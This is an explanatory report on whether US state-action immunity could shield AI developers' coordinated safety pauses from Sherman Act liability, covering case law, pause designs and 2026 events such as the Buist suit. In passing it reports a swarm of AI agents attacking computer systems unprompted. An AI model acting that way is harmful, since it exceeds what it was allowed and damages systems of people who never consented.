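# State-action immunity for AI safety agreements supervised by US states

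## Why do AI developers want antitrust protection for safety agreements?

State-action immunity is an exception to US antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. Federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state government has clearly authorized and actively supervises, even if the conduct is an agreement among rivals that would otherwise be illegal. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Parker v. Brown* (1943). A possible new use for it emerged in 2026, when frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, began to talk openly about slowing down together for safety. Antitrust law was an obstacle, which led to the proposal that a state authorize and supervise whatever the companies agree to do.

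In this report, a safety agreement is any agreement among rival AI developers that aims to reduce risk. Some are modest, such as two companies agreeing to test each other's models and share the results. The most ambitious is a coordinated pause, in which developers stop or slow the training or release of models under stated conditions.

AI developers usually say they need an agreement because a developer that stops alone merely changes who is in front. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made this argument. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its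 appeal, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Each developer may also have a reason to stay in the race if it thinks it is more careful than its rivals.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law of 1890, bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts interpret the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

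Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement by its type. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals agreed to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, the defendants have broken the law, and their good motives do not help them. Output limits are on the list because scarcity works like a price rise: if all the makers of a product agree to make less of it, buyers pay more or go without. The Supreme Court justified the shortcut in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, on the ground that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Yet it declined to use the shortcut in that very case, because a sports league cannot offer matches at all unless its members agree on some rules. (It struck down the television plan anyway.)

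The alternative is the rule of reason, which courts apply in most antitrust cases. Under this rule, a court examines an agreement's purpose and effects and weighs its benefits for competition against its harms. The defendant gets a hearing on the merits, but the hearing is long and expensive.

Three kinds of plaintiff can bring antitrust suits. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring civil cases, and the Department can also prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Private parties, meaning customers and competitors, bring most of the suits, partly because they collect three times their proven loss if they win. If an unlawful agreement cost ten million subscribers $10 each, the defendants would owe $300 million. The states and the subscribers could still sue if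 the federal government decided not to prosecute.

### Which agreements carry the most risk

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) is the most detailed treatment of AI safety agreements under antitrust law. It surveys what developers might do together and how a court might see it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models. Felstead thinks that such cross-testing, like the exchange of incident reports, is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. It does not reduce what either company sells. The risk is that developers also reveal release dates and pricing plans, which would help rivals coordinate even without a formal agreement. Early access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer these plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models already on the market, and *How Antitrust Can Promote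 AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have done so out of fear of regulators.

Congress has already given common standards partial protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge contracts for research joint ventures, and the work of standards bodies, by the rule of reason. Participants who notify the federal agencies can limit their exposure to actual damages instead of triple. A shared method for measuring whether a model can help someone build a weapon looks like the kind of work the Act covers. A standard that bars members from releasing a model until it passes a test is a harder case, because it keeps products off the market, and the Act excludes joint ventures' agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product. A safety motive also does not excuse an established antitrust offense, so developers who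 agreed on a minimum price to fund safety research could still face a per se charge of price fixing.

The coordinated pause is the most far-reaching of these agreements. Felstead works from the design in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research. The other developers receive notice and hold back their own similar models. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only once the models meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the legal risk depends on which one the developers choose.

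| Version | What the developers commit to | Risk under section 1, in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing required by law | Obeying a statute or regulation | None |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same outside auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure, its own or a rival's | Intermediate; the developers could argue for the rule of reason |
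| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers to commission tests, notify one another and pause | Considerable; it resembles an output limit that is illegal per se |

The auditor version tries to avoid a contract between competitors, but it only partly succeeds. No two developers sign the same agreement, yet one company's failed test still reduces another company's output. The arrangement is easier to defend because the auditor is independent and the triggers leave nobody any discretion.

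Agreement separates the legally risky version of a pause from the lawful ones, but it also makes a pause work. A developer will stop only if it trusts the others to stop, so a serious scheme needs firm commitments, a duty to notify, a way to verify compliance and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features establish that competitors have an agreement and what its terms are. A better-designed pause therefore gives a plaintiff a stronger case. A looser scheme would be easier to defend but would probably fail as the 2023 letter did.

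OpenAI's charter shows how easily a safety commitment could violate antitrust law. The company promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could arguably decide alone to stop competing, but it would need the rival's consent to assist. Felstead concludes that the clause, once in use, might amount to an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

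### Why "competition is unsafe" is a weak defense

Even if developers persuaded a court to judge their pause under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, they could not justify it by arguing that unrestrained competition in AI could kill people. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended the ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and refused to consider it as a justification. Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and a court applying the statute may not reopen that question for one industry. Under the rule of reason, a court can therefore count an agreement's benefits to competition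 in its favor, but not the harm it prevents by limiting competition.

Developers could try arguing instead that a pause makes models safer and therefore better products, but the engineers' claim was also about quality.

Felstead has some sympathy for the reply that frontier AI may differ in kind. Its risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and they fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. A client hiring an engineer can refuse a suspiciously cheap bid, but the victim of a cyberattack never chose the model used in it. The engineers' ban also covered every project and had no end date, whereas a monitored pause triggered by a failed test would apply only to models like the one that failed, and would lift once developers met the safety thresholds. Courts have also sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements that were new to them, as this one would be.

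The developers' appeal to the safety of outsiders is weaker than it looks, since a collapsing building also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the engineers' association did invoke public safety. The developers can still point to the scale of the harm and the narrow design of the restraint. Those arguments are enough for a respectable brief, but a company's general counsel would want much more certainty before signing an agreement that could bring years of litigation, triple damages and follow-on class actions. Felstead's larger point is that this prospect deters cooperation whether or not the developers would eventually win, and it probably deters some harmless kinds of cooperation as well.

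### The events of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). The essay gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to. In the first step of his three-step plan, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to do immediately and on its own. Companies in democratic countries then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

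The essay says that "pacing does not mean halting". This distinction matters less in law than in engineering, because rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly still limit what customers can buy. Amodei recognized this difficulty, calling some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asking the federal government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations.

Within hours, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that the company saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. Outsiders were less supportive, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and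 was preparing to sell shares to the public. Antitrust lawyers are familiar with the worry that an agreement to slow down tends to favor whoever is ahead when it begins.

On September 18, six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies formed their agreement largely through the public exchange of September 12. They trace its beginnings to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down alone and called for government support. The plaintiffs claim they were injured because slower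 improvement makes a subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" by which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the federal government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Felstead had drawn a similar distinction in June between a voluntary pause and a pausing agreement.

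The suit's weak point is the claim that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar conduct by rivals is not enough, and a plaintiff must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible. The fact that four executives applauded the same idea on the same day is some evidence, but it doesn't show that they committed to it, and Amodei's essay presents industry-wide limits as a future step. The subscribers will also find it hard to prove a loss, because the slowdown was less than a week old when they sued. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported. Even if the court dismisses the case, developers considering a formal agreement to pause, with signatures and inspectors, now know how quickly they could be sued.

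Amodei has since turned toward legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for an AI law. According to the outline in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. A limit imposed by Congress would raise no section 1 problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but Congress has not yet imposed one.

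A coordinated pause that met the tests for state-action immunity would be exempt from section 1 of the Sherman Act, so a court would dismiss a federal claim like the one in *Buist* without asking whether the pause was reasonable. Developers could then write down the commitments, inspections and penalties that a working pause needs, and they would answer for them to state officials instead of to plaintiffs seeking triple damages.

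## What is state-action immunity, and when is it needed?

Lawyers also call state-action immunity "Parker immunity", after the U.S. Supreme Court case *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a limit on how many raisins growers could sell. A coordinated pause resembles that limit because it also keeps a product off the market by common plan.

### The raisin program

In 1940 one district of California grew almost all the raisins that Americans ate, and nearly half of the world's crop. A 1933 state law let growers and officials hold back part of a crop to keep prices up. Ten growers could petition for a program. A state commission, most of whose members the governor appointed, then held a hearing and decided whether the program would prevent waste without giving growers unreasonable profits. If it approved, a committee chosen largely from the growers' nominees drafted the rules. The commission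 could change the draft after another hearing, and then the growers voted. The program took effect once 65 percent of them, owning 51 percent of the acreage, consented. It then bound everyone, and a grower who sold raisins without permission committed a crime.

The 1940 program let each grower sell only 30 percent of his standard raisins through ordinary channels. The rest went into pools that the committee controlled. The price to growers was $45 a ton before the program took effect and at least $55 immediately afterward.

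Brown grew some raisins but mainly bought and packed other people's, and he had already promised part of the 1940 crop to customers. He sued Parker, the state's director of agriculture, and other officials to stop them from enforcing the program against him. A federal trial court ruled for Brown, holding that the program burdened interstate commerce. At the Supreme Court, the federal government argued that the program violated the Sherman Act, even though its own Department of Agriculture had helped draft the program.

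The Court ruled for California. It assumed that growers who set up the same scheme by private contract would have broken the law, and that Congress had the power to forbid states from running such programs. But it found no sign that Congress had used that power when it passed the Sherman Act in 1890. The Act applies to "persons", including corporations, and nothing in its text suggests that Congress meant to restrain state governments. Its sponsor had told the Senate that it prevented only "business combinations". The Constitution treats the states as sovereign, so the Court would not infer from silence that Congress meant to override a state's control over its own officers. The growers' vote made no difference, because California had made the vote a condition of its own regulation and had adopted and enforced the result.

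Under the same opinion, a state cannot shield private violators of the Sherman Act merely by permitting the violation or "by declaring that their action is lawful". A one-sentence statute declaring AI safety agreements legal would therefore give them no immunity. California's raisin program had involved hearings, findings, a state power to rewrite the growers' draft, and criminal penalties, and *Parker* left open whether less would be enough.

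### The two tests

The Court gave a general answer in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) (*Midcal*). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their prices with the state, and every wholesaler in a trading area had to charge the price filed there for each brand. In 1978 the state accused Midcal, a distributor in southern California, of selling 27 cases of wine for less than the price on the Gallo winery's schedule. Midcal admitted the sales but argued that the pricing law conflicted with the Sherman Act, and the state courts agreed. The state did not appeal, but an association of liquor stores that supported the law took the case to the Supreme Court and lost.

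The Court drew two tests for immunity from its earlier decisions. The restraint must be "one clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy", and the state itself must actively supervise that policy. California easily passed the first test because its legislature had plainly meant to let producers control resale prices. It failed the second because, although officials punished anyone who departed from the filed prices, they did not set those prices, ask whether they were reasonable or monitor the market. The Court considered this private price fixing under a "gauzy cloak of state involvement".

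*Midcal* also lists examples of conduct that did and did not qualify for immunity. Virginia's bar association had no immunity for its schedule of minimum legal fees, because the state's supreme court had not required one. A utility had no immunity for a tariff that a state agency had passively accepted. But California could require carmakers to seek approval for a new dealership when an existing dealer objected, because the state held a hearing and decided the matter itself. Later decisions have refined both tests, the first on how explicit a statute must be and the second on how closely officials must supervise.

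A legislature could easily repeat the wine law's mistake with AI. Suppose a statute let developers agree on a pause and had the attorney general fine any company that broke the agreement. The companies would like the fines, since a pause needs penalties for cheating. But the state would be enforcing a private bargain without supervising it, as California did for Gallo. To supervise the agreement, officials would have to examine its terms and be able to change them.

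### Who has to pass the tests

The tests apply differently depending on who restrains competition.

| Who imposes the restraint | Clear articulation | Active supervision |
|---|---|---|
| State legislature, or state supreme court making rules for the state | Not required | Not required |
| City or other local government | Required | Not required |
| Private companies | Required | Required |

A law passed by a state legislature is the state's policy, so courts don't need to look for further authorization. The same is true of rules made by a state supreme court, such as Arizona's restrictions on advertising by lawyers. In *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that those restrictions were immune from the Sherman Act, although it struck them down on free-speech grounds.

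Cities are not sovereign and must show that the state gave them authority to limit competition. This can be easy to show. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991), Columbia, South Carolina, had restricted the size, location and spacing of billboards, which protected the company whose billboards were already standing. The state's zoning statutes mentioned only buildings and other structures, not billboards or competition, but the Court found them sufficient because zoning would foreseeably keep some newcomers out. Cities do not have to meet the supervision test because, as the Court reasoned in *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985), a private company is much more likely than a city to pursue its own interests in the state's name. State agencies and licensing boards are harder to classify, and courts treat boards run by members of the industry more like private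 companies.

AI developers would have to pass both tests if they needed immunity, but under some kinds of AI law they would not need it.

### Orders, delegated power and approved agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and a company that obeys a government order has not made one. The leading case is *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). In 1980 the voters of Berkeley, California, imposed rent ceilings on about 23,000 homes and put an appointed board in charge of adjusting them. Landlords argued that the ordinance was illegal price fixing because it set prices for nearly every rental in the city. The Court accepted that landlords who privately agreed to cap rents would have broken the law, even with good motives, and that the economic effect would have been much the same. It upheld the ceilings because the city had imposed them on its own authority. The landlords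 all faced the same rule, but there was "no meeting of the minds". Since the ordinance did not conflict with section 1, the Court did not need to consider state-action immunity.

A state could use the same approach for AI, with a law requiring every frontier developer to stop training any model that fails a state-run test. Several companies might stop in the same week, and their customers would wait as long for better models as they would under a private pact. But the companies would have made no agreement for a plaintiff to challenge under section 1. The state would not need to supervise anything for antitrust purposes, though it would presumably want to check that the developers had complied.

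The protection disappears if the order lets the companies decide what it requires. *Fisher* describes such rules as "hybrid" restraints, in which the government merely enforces private decisions. The Court considered one from New York in *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987). Liquor stores had to charge at least 112 percent of the bottle price that a wholesaler had "posted" with the state. But stores generally bought by the case, and the wholesaler could cut the case price without lowering the posted bottle price. If it posted $10 a bottle but sold cases at $9 a bottle, the store still had to charge $11.20, a markup of 24 percent. Wholesalers advertised these guaranteed margins to their customers. The state suspended one store's license for ten days because it sold two bottles to state investigators at only 18 percent above its actual cost.

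New York's policy was clear, but the Court held that the state did not supervise it, because wholesalers decided what to post and when to discount. A judge on New York's highest court had argued that the state did supervise the system, because its liquor authority could grant exceptions and the legislature often considered changes. The Court answered in a footnote that neither practice gave the state significant control over prices. The state also argued that there was no agreement to challenge. The Court replied that the scheme fell within section 1 because wholesalers held a degree of regulatory power over the stores.

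An AI law could have the same defect if it required every developer to follow whatever pause thresholds an industry forum adopts, because competitors would be setting the terms of the state's order. Developers could not defend themselves by saying that they had signed nothing. *324 Liquor* also suggests a way to avoid the problem. The Court noted that a simpler law, which required a markup of 12 percent over what the store actually paid, might satisfy the supervision test without case-by-case review. Under that law, the legislature would have fixed the formula, and wholesalers could not have manipulated it. By analogy, a pause would be easier to defend if the statute itself specified the test and the failing score.

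Developers might also negotiate a safety agreement among themselves, sign it and submit it to the state for approval. This is the arrangement that needs immunity, because it is plainly an agreement among competitors. The raisin program is the closest precedent, because growers proposed and drafted a limit on their own output and a public body could amend it before it took effect.

On antitrust grounds alone, a direct order is the safer choice. But a legislature would have to decide in advance which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what precautions would justify resuming work. Developers know more about these things, and the right answers may change between legislative sessions. An approved agreement lets the companies write the first draft and revise it as models change, but state officials must keep reviewing what they write. A state could also combine the two by ordering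 what it can specify and approving agreements on the rest. Each part would then need its own antitrust defense, so a statutory order to stop training would not protect a side agreement on what to do with the idle computers.

### Lobbying together for a law

Rival companies would probably have to work together to get any of these laws passed. Federal antitrust law allows them to jointly ask the government to restrict competition, even if their motives are selfish, under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965.

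The billboard dispute shows how far this protection extends. Columbia Outdoor Advertising controlled more than 95 percent of the city's billboard market. Its majority owner was a friend of the mayor and of council members, and the company occasionally gave money and free billboard space to their campaigns. When Omni, a competitor from Georgia, began putting up billboards in 1981, Columbia Outdoor's executives asked city officials for restrictions, and the city adopted them in 1982. A jury found that the city and the company had conspired, and it set damages at $1 million before they were tripled.

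The Supreme Court threw out the verdict in *Omni* by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that officials often do what some group of citizens urges, so an exception for "conspiracy" with officials would leave almost no regulation immune. It observed that one could describe the raisin program itself as a conspiracy of growers against consumers. It also refused to make immunity depend on whether a measure served the public interest, because that would require judges and juries to make a political judgment. The Court left open a possible exception for a state that acts as a buyer or seller in the market.

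A plaintiff therefore could not defeat a state's AI law by proving that the leading developers had lobbied for it to protect their lead. That may trouble anyone who suspects the companies' motives, as Karpf does, but under this doctrine they would have to seek a remedy through politics.

*Noerr-Pennington* has an exception for shams, in which a company uses the process of government to harm a rival and does not care about the outcome. The Court's example is filing frivolous objections to a rival's license application merely to cause expense and delay. A sincere campaign for an AI statute would not qualify. The more practical limit for developers is that the doctrine protects asking for a restraint but not adopting one privately in the meantime. In *Omni*, the Court left open a new trial over the incumbent's alleged private tactics, such as spreading false rumors about its competitor. The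 July 2026 statement cited in the *Buist* complaint should be protected insofar as it asked for government support, but a promise between two labs to slow down until a law passed would not be.

### The defense in court

A dispute over immunity can start in two ways. Someone may sue the companies for damages, as the subscribers did in *Buist*, and the companies then raise immunity as a defense. Or someone may ask a court to block the state law itself. Under *Rice v. Norman Williams Co.* (1982), this second kind of challenge succeeds only if the statute on its face conflicts irreconcilably with antitrust policy, so the possibility that companies will abuse the law is not enough.

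Challenges to such laws tend to come from inside the industry. Brown was a raisin packer, Midcal was a wine distributor, the Berkeley plaintiffs were landlords, and 324 Liquor was a store that wanted to charge less. Likewise, the first lawsuit against a state-supervised pause might come from a developer that wants to keep training.

In a suit for damages, the defendant has the burden of establishing immunity. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992) that companies claiming immunity for prices they had set themselves must show that state officials actually took the steps needed to review those prices. Developers would therefore need evidence that officials had used their power to review a pause, as well as the statute granting that power.

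That evidence may not be available at the start of a case, when defendants usually ask a judge to dismiss it. In the Ninth Circuit case *SolarCity v. Salt River Project* (2017), a public power district serving the area around Phoenix, Arizona, had adopted rates that penalized customers with their own solar panels. SolarCity, which sold and leased panels, sued the district for trying to preserve a monopoly, alleging that applications for new systems had fallen by 96 percent. The district claimed immunity as a subdivision of the state. The trial judge declined to dismiss the case, citing uncertainty about the details of the district's legal authority and business, and the district tried to appeal immediately.

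In federal court, a party must usually wait for a final judgment before it appeals. Judges make an exception for some immunities that protect a defendant from standing trial at all, since a later appeal could not undo the trial. The Ninth Circuit held that this exception does not cover state-action immunity. *Parker* interpreted what the Sherman Act prohibits, so the doctrine is a defense against liability, and a defendant who wrongly loses on it can have the judgment reversed afterward. The Justice Department had urged this result, and the court noted that it already treated *Noerr-Pennington* the same way.

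Other courts disagreed. According to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Nixes Immediate Appeals*, as of June 2017 the Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits refused immediate appeals, while the Fifth and Eleventh allowed them. The Eleventh stopped allowing them in 2021, in *SmileDirectClub v. Battle*. The SolarCity dispute reached the Supreme Court, but SCOTUSblog's page on *Salt River Project v. Tesla Energy Operations* records that the case ended in March 2018 without a ruling. That case concerned only public bodies, and private companies have a weaker claim to special treatment.

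The Ninth Circuit's rule binds federal trial courts in California, including the one hearing *Buist*. If a judge there refused to dismiss a suit over a state-approved pause, the developers would ordinarily have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considered their immunity. A trial judge can permit an earlier appeal, but the judge in the SolarCity case declined to. Developers would have the best chance of early dismissal if the state published its review of the agreement, with reasons, because a judge can usually consider official public records before the parties exchange evidence.

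## Why can a federal agency not grant the same immunity?

Frontier developers sell nationwide, so they might prefer a single federal approval to a bargain with a state legislature. But federal officials have less power here than a state does. *Parker* rests on the sovereignty of the states, and a federal agency is not sovereign; it has only the powers Congress gives it. Congress also wrote the Sherman Act, so an official who excused private companies from it without authority from Congress would be setting aside a statute.

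In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not reach the Postal Service, because it is part of the federal government. A maker of mail sacks had accused it of trying to create a monopoly in sacks. AI developers could not claim this protection for an agency's own conduct by acting with the agency's approval, because they would still be private companies. Milk dealers and oil companies made similar arguments during the New Deal, when the federal government often encouraged rivals to cooperate, and they lost.

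### Milk and gasoline

In *United States v. Borden* (1939), federal prosecutors accused milk distributors, a producers' cooperative, a drivers' union and Chicago officials of conspiring to fix milk prices and control the city's supply. The defendants relied on a 1937 agricultural law that let the secretary of agriculture sign marketing agreements with milk handlers, after notice and a hearing, and exempted those agreements from antitrust law. The secretary could also impose terms on the industry by order. No agreement or order was in force in Chicago during the period at issue, but the trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the secretary's power over milk marketing had displaced the Sherman Act.

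The Supreme Court reinstated most of the charges. Congress had protected only agreements that the secretary joined, so private agreements on the same subject were still illegal. The Court reasoned that if Congress had wanted to give further immunity, it "doubtless would have said so". A federal AI office that had the power to approve safety agreements but didn't use it would therefore not give anyone immunity.

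The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) had a stronger claim to official support. Small refiners in the 1930s had little storage and sold their surplus gasoline for whatever they could get, which lowered the market price on which many wholesale contracts depended. In response, the large companies each chose small refiners as "dancing partners" and bought their surplus. Federal policy favored steadier prices. In 1934 Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, who administered the industry's code of conduct under the National Industrial Recovery Act, had authorized an oil executive to organize committees against local price wars. The companies argued that federal officials had known of the buying programs and gone along with them.

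That recovery act offered antitrust immunity only for arrangements that the government had formally approved, and the companies had never obtained approval for the buying. The Court upheld the convictions, holding that the arrangements were not immune even if government employees had "winked at them or tacitly approved them". Congress had specified one way to get immunity, and "none other would suffice". Otherwise, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy.

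The Court added that even a formal approval would have lapsed in June 1935, when the act authorizing it expired. Some of the buying continued into 1936. Developers who relied on a temporary federal exemption would have the same problem if their pause outlasted the exemption.

A signed contract with a federal agency does not confer immunity either. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), a Minnesota utility that refused to carry other suppliers' electricity to certain towns cited restrictions in its contracts with the federal Bureau of Reclamation as a defense. The Supreme Court said that government contracting officers had no power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act.

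Courts can sometimes infer an antitrust exemption that Congress has not stated expressly. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court inferred one from the securities laws, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over the conduct in question and used it. But Congress had given the commission that authority, and Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier AI. Congress has also written express protections for particular kinds of cooperation, such as the antitrust defense in the Defense Production Act for participants in voluntary agreements sponsored by the government.

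### What a letter from an agency does

Companies that are unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the antitrust agencies in advance. At the Justice Department, they describe the plan and supply the relevant documents. The department's Antitrust Division may then issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue, or it may decline to answer. Under its regulations, the Division remains "completely free" to bring a case later if it comes to think the public interest requires one. According to the regulations, it has never brought a criminal case against companies that disclosed everything and were told it did not intend to sue. That matters for a coordinated pause because executives can go to prison for agreements that are illegal per se.

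The Federal Trade Commission's equivalent is the advisory opinion, which it gives on new or important questions. The commission can withdraw an opinion, but it will not proceed against a company for relying on it in good faith if the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly when told to. The commission's staff can also give advice, but this does not bind the commissioners.

Neither document changes the law. The Justice Department and the FTC cannot bind each other, and neither can stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. For example, New York, California and other states took their case against the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint to trial in December 2019, months after the Justice Department had agreed to let the merger proceed with conditions. The states lost, but the companies still had to go through the trial.

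A letter can also lose value when an administration changes. In 2015 the Justice Department told IEEE, an engineering standards body, that it did not intend to challenge IEEE's new patent policy. In 2020, under different leadership, the department wrote again to say that parts of its earlier analysis were out of date.

The Justice Department's business review letters are still useful for some agreements. In April 2020 the department quickly cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with federal agencies on getting masks and other supplies to hospitals during the pandemic. Those companies wanted to get more goods to customers faster. To clear a pause in AI development, the department would have to announce that it accepted an agreement to withhold products.

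Seeking a letter would also normally make the developers' proposal to agree, and its terms, public, because the Justice Department normally publishes the request along with its answer. If a subscriber then sued, the companies could show the judge the department's reasoning, but the judge could disagree with it.

The table compares these documents with the other federal responses that developers might hope for.

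| Federal action | Who would be bound | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | No one in law, though the department usually keeps to its stated intention | The FTC, states, private parties, and the department if it changes its mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC, for good-faith conduct before it withdraws the opinion | The Justice Department, states and private parties |
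| A speech by an official, or a voluntary accord with the White House | No one | Everyone |
| An exemption passed by Congress | Everyone who sues under federal antitrust law, for the conduct the exemption covers | Anyone with a claim under state antitrust law, unless Congress overrides that law as well |

State-action immunity is closer to the last row than to the first two, because it bars a subscriber's federal claim as well as the government's.

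### The requests of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that Amodei also thought government mediation would help. AI companies may have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

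An agency could respond to the narrow request with a letter saying that it did not object to a set of meetings, but the letter would bind, at most, that agency. Only Congress could grant the broad request. No federal agency could have waived the rights of the four subscribers who filed *Buist*, so an agency's "waiver" of a slowdown itself would have left the companies open to the same suit for triple damages.

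According to Stan, the subscribers assert in their complaint that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency compelled the conduct. They argue that asking for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and they cite Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. A day after Altman's statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

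This reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because a careful company might ask for legal certainty about something lawful. *Noerr-Pennington* also protects the request, although the Supreme Court noted in *Pennington* that a judge may still admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose of other conduct. A more practical difficulty is that the agencies advise on proposed conduct, so a company that starts before asking may have nothing left for them to review.

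Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University on September 15 that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, described this as his personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. His remarks therefore did not commit the FTC or anyone else, but they suggest that the agency would be skeptical of a request for an advisory opinion on a pause.

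Law360 attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to the administration. It expresses the same suspicion that the leading companies want to protect their position, and it has no legal effect either. Rejecting an exemption is not a decision that every joint safety project is illegal, and private plaintiffs would still have to prove their case.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei later wrote that it also encouraged steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his plan. Most of this needs no immunity, because a company that improves its own controls does not reduce what it sells. The signatories would risk antitrust liability if they used the accord to agree on how fast to release models.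 Under *Socony-Vacuum*, the president's encouragement would not protect them, because the accord is not an act of Congress.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in 2026, while Congress was still negotiating it. If enacted, the exemption would have bound the subscribers, the federal agencies, and state attorneys general suing under federal law. But courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and under *Borden* it would have covered only the conduct Congress described. A clause about sharing safety information, for example, would not have covered a promise to stop training.

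### Is guidance enough?

Many antitrust specialists think the developers do not need an exemption. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, asked a group of them whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Another thought a standards body could handle safety concerns under existing law. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

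One respondent's reason was that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Others feared that Congress would write a clumsy law that technology would soon make outdated, whereas an agency can revise its guidance more easily. One supporter of review letters, though, wished they had more confidence in the current agencies. These are specialists' opinions and do not bind any agency, court or plaintiff.

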